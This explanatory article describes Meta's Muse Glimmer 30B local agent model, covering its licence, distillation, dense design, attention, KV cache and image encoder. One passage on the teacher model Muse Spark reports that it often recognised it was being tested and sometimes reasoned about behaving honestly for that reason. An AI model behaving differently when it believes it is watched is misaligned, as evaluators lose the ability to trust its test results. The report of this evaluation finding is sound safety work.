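# Muse Glimmer: how Meta's 30-billion-parameter local agent model was built and how it performs

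## What Muse Glimmer is and what it was built from

Muse Glimmer is an AI model that Meta released on 10 August 2026 for running software agents on a personal computer. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a mail search or a calendar, and reading their results. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, or weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model. It fits on one Mac or PC with 24 to 32 GB of memory, accepts text and images, and produces text. Meta built it by distillation, training it as a "student" to imitate a much larger "teacher", Meta's Muse Spark model.

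Muse Glimmer is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run them. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's page for the compressed files, lists two compressed versions of the language model, one for machines with 24 GB of memory and a slightly more accurate one for 32 GB. Two smaller files go with them. An image encoder turns pictures into numbers that the language model can process, and a draft model speeds up writing by predicting a stretch of text that the main model then checks all at once. The draft model is optional, and users who need only text can also leave out the encoder. The full-precision weights, the usual starting point for further training, are on a separate page.

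Meta published a technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), on 26 October, eleven weeks after releasing the weights. In it, the Muse Glimmer team describes the architecture, the training stages and Meta's test results. The team calls the model open-source, but Meta released only the weights. The team describes the training data only as public material, data from third parties, and information from Meta's own products and services. Outsiders can therefore run the model, alter it and train it further, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

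All the released files carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notices. Meta released its earlier open-weight models, the Llama series, under its own licences, which required, for example, any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) calls the new terms "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

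### How an agent books a meeting

A user might type, "Priya wants to discuss the budget. Find an hour next week and book it." A language model only turns text into more text, so it needs a program to connect it to the user's mailbox and calendar. Developers call this program a harness, and Meta names OpenClaw and Hermes Agent as suitable harnesses for Muse Glimmer.

The harness first combines its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request into one text, and passes it to the model. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is short structured text requesting a mailbox search for Priya's name. The harness runs the search, adds the emails it finds to the text and runs the model again. In one email, Priya writes that she is free on Tuesday after two. The model's next call requests the user's free hours on Tuesday, and another creates the event.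 If the calendar returns an error, the model has to work out what went wrong and try a different call. The ReAct paper established this alternation of reasoning and acting in 2023, and according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* it underlies most agents that run on language models today.

Each of these steps is a series of predictions about tokens. A token is the unit of text or image that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one, and Muse Glimmer has a vocabulary of 202,048 of them. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of 52 transformer layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text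 and repeats the process for the next.

Attention is what connects the start time in the calendar call to a remark in an email thousands of tokens earlier. In each layer the model computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query *q* of the current token with the key *k* of each token so far. In the standard form of the calculation, the weight on token *i* is

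*a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens in view. The weights add up to 1. The result of the attention step is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so a token whose key closely matches the query contributes most. When the model is about to write the hour of the meeting, the words "Tuesday after two" should receive much of the weight.

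The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The cache takes up memory in addition to the parameters and, unlike the parameters, grows with the text. For example, a mailbox search can return dozens of long emails, which all remain in the text while the agent moves on to the calendar. *Muse Glimmer 30B* names the cache as the main demand on memory beyond the parameters in long agent sessions. An agent model for a home computer has to keep both small.

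### Why run an agent locally

Most capable models run in data centres. Oberoi (2026), in *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC*, describes how the user's request usually leaves the device with its data, a server processes it and the answer comes back. Every email the meeting agent opens therefore goes to the company that runs the model. Many people and employers would hesitate to allow that. Constellation Research, in *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, says companies want local models for privacy and data control, and that Muse Glimmer may find an audience for that reason.

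When the model runs locally, its reading and reasoning stay on the user's machine, but the reply to Priya is still sent out, and the agent could mistakenly include something private in it. The second advantage, offline use, is also limited. In its announcement, as reproduced by IT-Online, Meta promises AI "with or without an Internet connection". The model does work without one, but the agent can't fetch new email. Offline use suits work on files already on the disk, such as program code or a folder of documents.

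Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a release-day post from the company that hosts the files, adds lower cost to the advantages of running the model locally. Providers of cloud models generally charge by the token, and an agent that reads a mailbox and reasons at every step uses many tokens. A local model has no such charge, though its owner pays for the computer and the electricity. The savings depend on how heavily people use the model and whether they already own a suitable machine.

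Users mainly give up capability. Meta describes Muse Glimmer as "generally less capable than Muse Spark". Compression reduces accuracy slightly further, and most home users cannot avoid it because Hugging Face gives a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory as the practical minimum for the uncompressed model. Users also lose the filters that a cloud provider can place around its model. Meta strongly recommends that developers add safeguards around Muse Glimmer, but people who run it on their own computers have to install these themselves.

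Willison tried a compressed version on a machine with 128 GB of memory on release day. He asked it how login worked in Datasette, a software project, and it explored the code through a series of tool calls before answering. It also described a photograph of two pelicans in detail. When he asked it to draw a pelican, it included all the parts, but they were "pretty jumbled together". These were single trials by one user, but they show the model doing agent work outside Meta. He also liked the model's size because it leaves room for other programs on a computer with 32 GB of memory or more.

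### Muse Spark, the teacher

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit that Meta had set up the year before and spent billions of dollars on, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark was closed. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and selected customers could use it through an API, but nobody outside the company could download it. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) treated this as a turn away from Meta's open-source strategy. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Muse Glimmer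 came out four months after Muse Spark.

Meta's main publications about the April model are a launch post and a longer safety report. The post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), describes a model that takes in images and text, reasons before it answers and can use tools, but it doesn't give a parameter count. Meta also reports there that it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and concluded that its new training method reached the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation.

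The post also reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta's follow-up found early signs that this awareness affected behaviour in a small subset of tests, none of them about dangerous capabilities, and Meta went ahead with the release.

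Muse Spark matched the best models of that spring on some measures. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* reports that it scored 74.8 percent on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, against 73.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also led on a set of hard health questions, with 42.8 percent against 40.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both comparisons come from Meta's own tests, and Meta's reputation for benchmarking had suffered after critics alleged that benchmark answers had got into Llama 4's training data. A Meta executive at the time denied the allegation.

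The teacher was weaker at coding, and in April Meta acknowledged gaps in "long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows". An update released in July, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard, as Fortune (2026) reported. The teacher was a strong model, but its acknowledged weaknesses were in the kind of work Meta designed the student to do. The student still comes close to the teacher on at least one test, DeepSearchQA. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports a score of 74.6 percent for Muse Glimmer, almost exactly the teacher's April score, although Meta may not have run the two tests in the same way.

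### The August announcement and the Muse Spark 1.2 pledge

Muse Glimmer was released with an essay of about 6,500 words in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. As Fortune (2026) summarised it, he presented open American models as the way to challenge Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and urged Washington to support them. Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of the teacher, in the next few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released them a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's own engineers, explains that this version has extra safety training because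 an open model has to resist misuse without a provider's filters. Its terms are narrower than Muse Glimmer's, as Meta's own Muse Model License lets many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

Muse Spark Open, the October release, has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Muse Glimmer. This gives an idea of the size gap between teacher and student but doesn't confirm the teacher's size, because Muse Spark Open is a later version than the April model and *Muse Glimmer 30B* refers to the teacher simply as Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion parameters for any one token, not many more than Muse Glimmer's 30 billion. But the computer has to hold all 816 billion, because the next token may need different ones, so memory, more than the amount of calculation per token, keeps a model like this off an ordinary PC. To run it at home, Meta suggests a pair of Apple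 Mac Studios with up to 512 GB of memory each.

### The two comparison models

Meta measures Muse Glimmer mainly against two open-weight models of nearly the same size. Gemma4-31B, from Google DeepMind, is the largest dense model in the Gemma 4 family (a dense model uses all its parameters for every token). The smallest dense Gemma 4 has 2.3 billion parameters. *Muse Glimmer 30B* notes that Google, like Meta, worked on compression and the KV cache to reduce the family's memory use. Qwen3.6-27B comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, and its launch title promised "flagship-level coding in a 27B dense model" (cited in *ASTERISM*, 2026).

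Muse Glimmer is also dense, so the weights of all three models take up similar amounts of memory at the same level of compression. Someone with a 32 GB machine could reasonably choose any of them. In Meta's results, Muse Glimmer beats Gemma4-31B on most tests and Qwen3.6-27B on somewhat more than half, but the independent index Raschka consulted in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* places it slightly behind the Qwen model.

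## The language model's layers and memory use

Muse Glimmer and the two models Meta compares it with are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for each token. Most of the largest models, including Muse Spark Open, are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Each layer of an MoE model has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, in place of one large block. A small router network scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

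An MoE model therefore has two sizes. According to *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model uses, and the number of active parameters influences how much computation each token requires. Meta designed Muse Glimmer for a memory limit of 32 GB. Idle experts would use some of that memory, so Meta tested whether they were worth including.

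### The test of dense against mixture-of-experts

*Muse Glimmer 30B* describes three "ladders", each a series of models of increasing size. One ladder used dense models. The other two used mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, with one expert in eight (1:8) or one in sixteen (1:16) active for each token. Meta gave each ladder a target model that would fit into 32 GB and estimated how many tokens it could train that model on in the available processor time. The estimates were 550 tokens per parameter for the dense model, 2,800 for the 1:8 model and 6,000 for the 1:16 model. The MoE models can train on more text because they need less computation per token.

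Meta scored the models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text, so a lower score means better predictions. For each ladder, it fitted a power law relating the score to training time on graphics processors (GPUs), then compared the three curves. The dense design needed only 40 to 50 percent of the GPU time to reach the same score, so Meta chose a dense model with 30 billion parameters.

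The likely reason is that extra text brings diminishing returns. Meta does not specify whether its token rates count all parameters or only the active ones, but the numbers fit a count of all parameters. A model that uses a fifth of its parameters per token can train on about five times as many tokens with the same computation, and 2,800 tokens per parameter is about five times 550. If so, a dense model with 30 billion parameters would train on about 16.5 trillion tokens, and MoE models of that total size would train on 84 trillion and 180 trillion. All three far exceed the common guideline of 20 tokens per parameter for adequate training, and at that point more computation per token seems to help more than additional tokens.

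The result also depends on Meta's estimate of GPU hours, which it based on how fully it expected each target model to use the processors. A more efficient way of training MoE models would therefore narrow the gap. Bits per byte measures text prediction, and Meta reports no agent tests of the MoE models.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite at smaller scales, after training nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 of about 7 billion. An MoE model with about 20 percent of its parameters active beat a dense model with the same total size and training computation. The MoE model needed more tokens, but repeating the training text could supply them. The models were trained on about 200 billion tokens each on average, which kept them well below Meta's rates. The share of active parameters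 may matter too. Meta's ratios count only experts, but the attention part of an MoE layer always runs, so the 1:8 design could have been close to the 20 percent optimum, while the 1:16 design was probably below it.

A second contrary result comes from Meta's own *MobileMoE* paper (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied models for phones, with 1.3 to 5.3 billion parameters in total and less than a billion active. With memory again held fixed, its scaling law predicts that MoE models do better than dense ones at any memory size above 0.25 GB. The researchers fitted that law for a training budget of 5 × 10²⁰ operations, while Muse Glimmer, at 550 tokens per parameter, would need several thousand times as many. But long training alone may not explain the disagreement, because the finished phone models were trained on about 6 trillion tokens, more than 1,000 per parameter, and still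 matched or beat dense models from other developers. Those developers used different data and methods, so this comparison is less controlled than Meta's ladders. Together, the studies support the choice of a dense model for Meta's size and budget, but they don't show that dense models are generally better when memory is limited.

### What the comparison leaves out

Meta held memory and training computation fixed but did not account for generation speed, where MoE models have the advantage. To generate each token, the computer has to read every parameter used for that token from memory, and for a single user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) calculates the memory traffic for the uncompressed Gemma4-31B on a data-centre GPU. With three requests of about 32,000 tokens each, every step reads about 62 GB of weights and 10.6 GB of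 KV cache, so the weights account for about 85 percent of the traffic.

An MoE model avoids most of that reading. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists an MoE model, 26B-A4B, alongside the dense 31B. In compressed form, the MoE model takes up 16.2 GB, of which 2.8 GB is active for any one token, while the dense model takes up 19.2 GB and uses all of it. The MoE model therefore reads about a seventh as much weight data per token. The speed-up is smaller because other work takes time too. On phones, Chen and colleagues measured MoE generation at 2.2 to 3.4 times the speed of a dense model whose weights took up similar memory. Faster generation would help an agent that reasons at length before each tool call, and Meta tries to recover some of that speed with its draft model.

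Google's scores for the two Gemma models suggest that the MoE model's speed comes with lower quality on some agent tasks. On Terminal Bench Hard, which tests difficult command-line tasks, the dense model scored 36.0 and the MoE model 14.0. In simulated customer service for a telecoms company, they scored 69.3 and 43.0. But the two were almost level on the airline and retail versions of that test, and on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems the dense model led by only 89.2 to 88.3. The dense model also has about 5 billion more total parameters, so its lead does not come from the design alone. Still, the large gaps on some agent tasks fit Meta's decision to favour quality over speed.

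Muse Glimmer comes only as a dense model, while Google and Alibaba each offer both a dense and an MoE model at about this size. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* describes the dense version as simpler to deploy because it has no routing. Its MoE counterpart, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token.

### Where the parameters are

Most of a model's parameters are entries in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. A matrix that turns a vector of length *m* into one of length *n* has *m* × *n* entries. Between layers, Muse Glimmer represents each token as a vector of 6,656 numbers, a length Meta calls the hidden dimension. Readers can calculate the parameter count from this and the other dimensions Meta publishes.

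| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 6,656 × 4,096 | 27.3 million |
| Keys and values | 2 × 6,656 × 256 | 3.4 million |
| Attention gate | 6,656 × 4,096 | 27.3 million |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 6,656 | 27.3 million |
| Feed-forward block | 3 × 6,656 × 19,968 | 398.7 million |
| **One layer** | sum of the above | **483.9 million** |
| All 52 layers | 52 × 483.9 million | 25.16 billion |
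| Token embedding | 202,048 × 6,656 | 1.34 billion |
| Output projection | 6,656 × 202,048 | 1.34 billion |
| Image encoder | figure from Meta | 1.8 billion |
| **Whole model** | | **about 29.6 billion** |

The attention matrices come to about 85 million parameters per layer, and the feed-forward block has almost five times as many. It has three matrices because it uses a design called SwiGLU:

FFN(*x*) = *W*₃ (SiLU(*W*₁*x*) ⊙ *W*₂*x*)

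Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ each expand the token's vector from 6,656 to 19,968 numbers, and ⊙ multiplies the two results entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero, so the *W*₁ branch controls how much of the *W*₂ branch gets through. *W*₃ then shrinks the result back to 6,656 numbers. These blocks hold about 20.7 billion parameters across the 52 layers, or about 70% of the model's parameters.

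The token embedding is a lookup table that supplies each token's starting vector, and the output projection turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some models use one matrix for both, but Meta used separate matrices, which adds 1.34 billion parameters.

Meta's specifications mention gated attention but not the size of the gate, which can be inferred from the parameter count. Without a gate matrix, the 52 layers would have only 23.75 billion parameters. The total matches Meta's figure of 25.16 billion if the gate matrix is as large as the query matrix, with a separate gate value for each of the 4,096 numbers that attention produces.

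### How attention works in each layer

Each layer runs the attention calculation several times in parallel, and each run is called a head. Each head learns its own way of forming queries, so one might pick out dates while another links a pronoun to a name. Muse Glimmer has 32 query heads per layer, each working with vectors of 128 numbers. In the original transformer design, each head also has its own keys and values. Muse Glimmer uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. Each layer has two key-value heads, each shared by 16 query heads. This makes the KV cache 16 times smaller than it would be with 32 key-value heads.

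Sharing the same keys among 16 query heads reduces variety across the heads. Raschka calls the 16-to-1 ratio "very extreme". Gemma4-31B also has 32 query heads, but it has 16 key-value heads in its local layers and 4 in its global layers. Qwen's published specifications for Qwen3.6-27B list 24 query heads and 4 key-value heads in the layers that use ordinary attention.

Meta saves more memory by limiting attention in most layers, called local layers, to a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. The remaining global layers attend to the whole text. Three local layers and one global layer form a block, which the model repeats 13 times, according to Hugging Face, for a total of 52 layers. The text of *Muse Glimmer 30B* and Meta's model card both give this pattern, but the report's summary table lists two local layers followed by a global one. This is evidently a misprint, because 52 is not divisible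 by three.

If Priya's email in the meeting example is 20,000 tokens back when the agent creates the calendar event, only the 13 global layers can look up "Tuesday after two" directly. Local layers can pass information along in steps, each reaching up to 2,047 tokens further back, but three in a row cover only about 6,000 tokens. Gemma4-31B relies even more on local layers, with five for every global layer, and their windows are only 1,024 tokens.

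#### Word order

Attention as described so far takes no account of word order, because the score *q* · *k* depends only on the contents of the two vectors. In its local layers, Muse Glimmer adds order with rotary position embeddings. The method treats the 128 numbers of a query or key as 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For pair *j*, counting from 0, and position *m*, the angle is

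*m* × 500,000^(−2*j*/128)

When the model compares a rotated query with a rotated key, their positions affect the score only through the difference between them. The layer can therefore distinguish a word three tokens back from the same word 300 tokens back. The early pairs of dimensions rotate quickly and capture short distances, while the later pairs rotate slowly and capture long distances.

The global layers have no such rotation. They rely on what the local layers have already added to each token's vector about its surroundings. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, this makes the model "extendable" to longer texts. A longer text produces no rotations that were absent from training, because the local layers only compare tokens at most 2,047 positions apart and the global layers don't use rotation. Both rivals rotate only some of the numbers in each head. Gemma4-31B rotates 128 of 512 in its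 global layers, and Qwen3.6-27B rotates 64 of 256 in its ordinary attention layers.

#### Normalization and gating

Muse Glimmer normalizes each query and key by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, because attention scores can become unstable if queries and keys grow too large during training. It then multiplies the queries by a scale factor that makes attention sharper, as Hugging Face explains.

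A simplified case shows why the factor is useful. After normalization, a vector of 128 numbers has length √128, or about 11.3, so the standard score *q* · *k* / √128 cannot exceed 11.3. Suppose one token in a text of 131,072 has that maximum score and all the others score zero. That token receives only 38 percent of the attention, because the others' tiny weights add up. Doubling the queries raises its share above 99.9 percent.

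After the attention step, the model calculates a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the result and multiplies the entry by it, so the gate can turn an entry down or switch it off. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head without a gate has to bring in information from some tokens even when no earlier token is relevant. Raschka writes that gated attention has become common in recent models.

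### How much memory the KV cache needs

With the number of heads and the window size, it is possible to calculate the size of the KV cache. For each token, a layer stores a key and a value for each of two heads, and each of these is a vector of 128 numbers. In BF16, the 16-bit format of the uncompressed model, a number takes up two bytes:

2 (key and value) × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 1,024 bytes

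This is exactly 1 KiB per layer per token. The 13 global layers keep an entry for every token in the text, while the 39 local layers can discard entries older than 2,048 tokens. For a text of *T* tokens, the cache in KiB is therefore

13 × *T* + 39 × min(*T*, 2,048)

At 131,072 tokens, the standard maximum, the cache takes up 1,664 MiB for the global layers and 78 MiB for the local ones, or about 1.7 GiB in total. If all 52 layers were global, it would take up 6.5 GiB. If the local layers kept their windows but keys and values were not shared, it would take up 27 GiB (about 29 GB), leaving almost no room for the model on a 32 GB machine.

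Raschka compares the three models by cache per token in BF16, giving 52 KiB for Muse Glimmer, 64 KiB for Qwen3.6-27B and 840 KiB for Gemma4-31B. These figures include every layer that stores keys and values, without applying the cap on local layers. They are accurate for short texts but misleading for long agent sessions, because Gemma's cache appears 16 times as large as Muse Glimmer's, while Qwen's appears only slightly larger than Muse Glimmer's.

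Qwen3.6-27B has no sliding windows. According to Qwen, 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention over the whole text, with 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers each. Each of these layers needs another 4 KiB of memory for every token, which adds up to the 64 KiB per token that Raschka gives. The other 48 layers use Gated DeltaNet, a method that condenses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. If each of the 48 value heads in a layer keeps a grid of 128 × 128 numbers, as is usual for this method, these layers need about 72 MiB in total.

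Each of Gemma4-31B's 50 local layers stores 16 KiB per token, but only for the last 1,024 tokens, so together they never need more than 800 MiB. The memory used by its 10 global layers depends on the software. These layers have no separate value matrix and derive both key and value from the same vector, which Google's design uses to shrink the global cache by up to 37.5 percent. But the open serving programs that Bainsla checked still store a full key and a full value, using 8 KiB per layer per token. Raschka's figure of 840 KiB appears to count the shared vector only once. With full keys and values, the same calculation gives 880 KiB.

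| Model | Raschka's figure per token | Growth per token in a long text | Cache at 32,768 tokens | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 52 KiB | 13 KiB | 0.5 GiB | 1.7 GiB |
| Qwen3.6-27B (without fixed memory) | 64 KiB | 64 KiB | 2.0 GiB | 8.0 GiB |
| Gemma4-31B, full keys and values | – | 80 KiB | 3.3 GiB | 10.8 GiB |
| Gemma4-31B, with Google's saving | 840 KiB | 50 KiB | 2.3 GiB | 7.0 GiB |

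The figures outside Raschka's column are calculated from the published dimensions, and measurements support those for Gemma. Bainsla ran the model in vLLM, a widely used serving program, and found that one request took up 3.29 GiB at 32K tokens and 5.79 GiB at 64K, compared with the calculated 3.28 and 5.78 GiB. Bainsla also built a prototype that stores the shared numbers only once, which cut the cache to 2.46 GiB at 32K. This is slightly more than the ideal figure in the table because vLLM's fixed block size wastes some space.

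At full context length, Muse Glimmer's cache is a little over a fifth the size of Qwen's and less than a sixth the size of Gemma's as vLLM stores it. This is a smaller advantage over Gemma than Raschka's figures suggest, but a much larger one over Qwen. Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve its size for any of the models, with some loss of precision. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives 1.10 GB for Gemma4-31B's 8-bit cache at 32K tokens, and the same calculation gives 0.26 GB for Muse Glimmer. Muse Glimmer's compressed weights already take up almost 20 GB, so on a 32 GB machine the size of the cache affects how long an agent can work before it runs out of memory.

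### The alternative Meta rejected

Meta also tried to shrink the cache with multi-head latent attention, which was developed by DeepSeek. This method stores one compressed vector per token, from which the model can recover the keys and values of all heads. Meta tested a simplified version in the global layers, with a single joint vector in place of each separate key and value. One variant kept the same number of heads, which halved the cache, while the other doubled the number of heads and left the cache the same size. Both did worse than grouped-query attention on long-context tests such as RULER, which checks whether a model can find and combine information scattered through a long text.

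*Muse Glimmer 30B* gives no scores for this experiment, so the size of the loss is unknown. Halving the cache of the 13 global layers would have saved only about 0.8 GiB at 131,072 tokens. Google does something similar in Gemma 4, using keys as values, but the keys in Gemma's global layers hold 2,048 numbers per token, compared with 256 in Muse Glimmer. This difference may be why sharing worked for Google and not for Meta. The experiment also does not show how DeepSeek's full method would have performed.

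### The length of the context window

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can work with at once, including its own reasoning. Meta lists Muse Glimmer's window as "131,072+" tokens. It reached this length late in training by extending the window from 32K to 128K tokens. Both rivals support twice as much. Qwen lists 262,144 tokens for Qwen3.6-27B, and up to 1,010,000 with an extension. Raschka considers Muse Glimmer's window reasonable but "maybe on the shorter end" for agents.

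Muse Glimmer's cache would take up about 3.3 GiB at 262,144 tokens, less than half of what Qwen3.6-27B needs at 131,072, so memory is not what limits the length of text it can handle. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer*, a guide from a company that publishes its own compressed versions of the model, gives 262,144 tokens as the maximum. The design makes that length possible, but Meta trained the model on texts of up to 128K tokens, and the guide includes no tests of how well it handles longer ones.

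Users may get a much smaller context window than they expect, because the server program in llama.cpp, a popular tool for running models locally, divides the window among the requests it handles at the same time. The sample command on Meta's model card sets aside 131,072 tokens for four requests, so each gets 32,768. A request that runs out of space returns no answer and no error message, so in a benchmark it looks like a wrong answer. For evaluations, Meta recommends giving each of the four requests the full 131,072 tokens, which brings the combined cache to about 6.8 GiB.

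## How the model takes in images and screens

An agent sometimes needs information that is not available as text, such as a chart in an attachment, a scanned invoice or the window of a program that offers no tools. Muse Glimmer's image encoder, the Perception Encoder, turns a picture into vectors of the same length as those for words. These image tokens join the text tokens in one sequence and pass through the same 52 layers. Loading the encoder takes about 2 GB of extra memory.

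### From pixels to tokens

Muse Glimmer's software resizes the whole picture once, keeping its proportions, so that it fits a grid. *Muse Glimmer 30B* contrasts this with tiling, in which many models cut a large picture into tiles and add a small copy of the whole as an overview. A single resize avoids splitting buttons or words across tiles and uses no extra tokens for an overview.

The encoder divides the resized picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. According to Hugging Face, each patch has room for two video frames with three colour channels, which makes 2 × 3 × 14 × 14 = 1,176 numbers. A still picture presumably fills both frames with the same content. The encoder uses a matrix to turn these numbers into a vector of 1,536 numbers, then adds a second vector that marks the patch's position in the picture.

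The patches then go through 50 transformer layers. A full-HD screenshot has more than 10,000 patches, so comparing every patch with every other would take over 100 million comparisons per attention head. To reduce this computation, the encoder uses three local layers for every global one, as the language model does, but its local windows are small areas of the picture. The encoder also uses a two-dimensional version of the language model's rotary method, so attention can depend on both the horizontal and vertical distance between two patches.

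After the last layer, a step called pixel shuffle joins the vectors of each 2 × 2 group of patches end to end. Four vectors of 1,536 numbers become one of 6,144, which cuts the number of tokens to a quarter without discarding any numbers. *Muse Glimmer Vision*, immanuelpeter's repackaging of the encoder for separate use, lists three matrices that then convert each vector to the length the language model uses, from 6,144 numbers to 4,096, again to 4,096, and finally to 6,656. Together they have about 69 million parameters.

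### Why Meta froze the encoder

Meta kept the encoder frozen, so its parameters never changed during Muse Glimmer's training. Training a network usually takes about three times as much computation as running it, because the software also has to work out how each parameter should change. With a frozen encoder, the software can skip that extra computation and use less memory. Freezing also prevents long training on text and code from degrading the encoder's vision. At least the last of the three matrices must have changed during Muse Glimmer's training, because its output has to suit this particular language model.

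Muse Glimmer's image encoder derives from one that Meta trained on 5.4 billion pairs of images and captions, described in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Meta used contrastive learning, in which an image encoder and a text encoder learn to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption, and dissimilar vectors for mismatched pairs. The image encoder then trained briefly on 22 million captioned videos. Its largest version has 50 layers, as Muse Glimmer's encoder does, and the same width.

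Bolya and colleagues found that the middle layers held the most useful information for many tasks, and that the later layers held less of it. They called the last layer's results "abysmal" for some tasks, including locating objects through a language model. Training a model to match whole pictures to captions rewards a good summary of the scene, and the final layers seem to specialize in producing that summary at the expense of detail.

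To fix this, they trained the encoder further together with a small language model. In a trial run, they connected the language model to different layers of the encoder. It averaged 65.9 on questions about charts and documents when connected to layer 47, but only 56.6 when connected to layer 50, the last. They therefore discarded the last three layers and trained the rest on 70 million examples. The retrained encoder was clearly better on reading tasks than any layer of the original. It also became much better at locating objects, although the training examples included no such task.

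Meta must have trained Muse Glimmer's encoder further before freezing it, because the original 2025 encoder processed video frames one at a time and had no two-frame patches. Without further training, the original's weak final layers would probably have hurt Muse Glimmer. The extra training may have included work with a language model, but the encoder isn't the published language-trained version, since it still has all 50 layers. Muse Glimmer scores about 93 percent on ScreenSpot v2, a test of locating items on ordinary screens, which suggests that enough detail reaches the output. Meta has published no comparison with an unfrozen encoder, so how much freezing hurts performance is unknown.

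### How many tokens a screenshot takes up

Each image token covers 28 × 28 pixels, or two patches in each direction. An image's token count is therefore roughly its width times its height in pixels, divided by 784.

| Image | Cells | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 448 × 448 pixels | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| 1920 × 1080 screenshot | about 69 × 39 | about 2,700 |
| 3840 × 2160 screenshot, if there were no cap | about 137 × 77 | about 10,500 |
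| Largest image allowed | for example, 64 × 64 | 4,096 |

The cap corresponds to about 3.2 million pixels. A full-HD screenshot fits under it, but the software has to shrink a 4K screenshot to about 62 percent of its width and height. Letters 20 pixels high shrink to about 12, which makes small labels harder to read.

In Meta's test of desktop control, the agent keeps up to 19 screenshots in its context. At full-HD size, these take up about 51,000 tokens, or 39 percent of the standard window of 131,072. The cache grows by 13 KiB per token, so the screenshots need about 0.6 GiB of memory, which is a minor concern compared with the space they take up in the window. Meta's sample llama.cpp command allows 32,768 tokens per request, enough for 12 full-HD screenshots and almost nothing else.

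A single screenshot is also longer than the 2,048-token window of the local layers. If the tokens enter row by row from the top, as is usual, the window covers only the last 30 of the 39 rows when the model starts to write. By then, only the 13 global layers can directly access the top quarter of the screen, where many programs have their menus.

Dropping old screenshots also adds processing. The stored keys and values of later tokens depend on what came before them, so after removing the oldest screenshot the software normally has to process the remaining ones again. It could have to reprocess almost 50,000 tokens at every step, and the delay would be more noticeable on a home computer than in a data centre. A harness could make this less frequent by removing several screenshots at a time. Text from a tool uses far fewer tokens than a screenshot. For example, a list of next week's free hours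 might take a hundred tokens, while a picture of the same calendar takes 2,700.

### Video, sound and output

Muse Glimmer outputs only text, so it can't draw a picture or speak. It can still act on what it sees, because it can write the coordinates of a click as text and the harness then carries out the click. It can also mark an object in a photograph by writing the coordinates of a box around it. In an example from Hugging Face, a user shows the model a photograph of San Francisco and asks what to wear there. The model has to recognize the city and put its name into a call to a weather tool.

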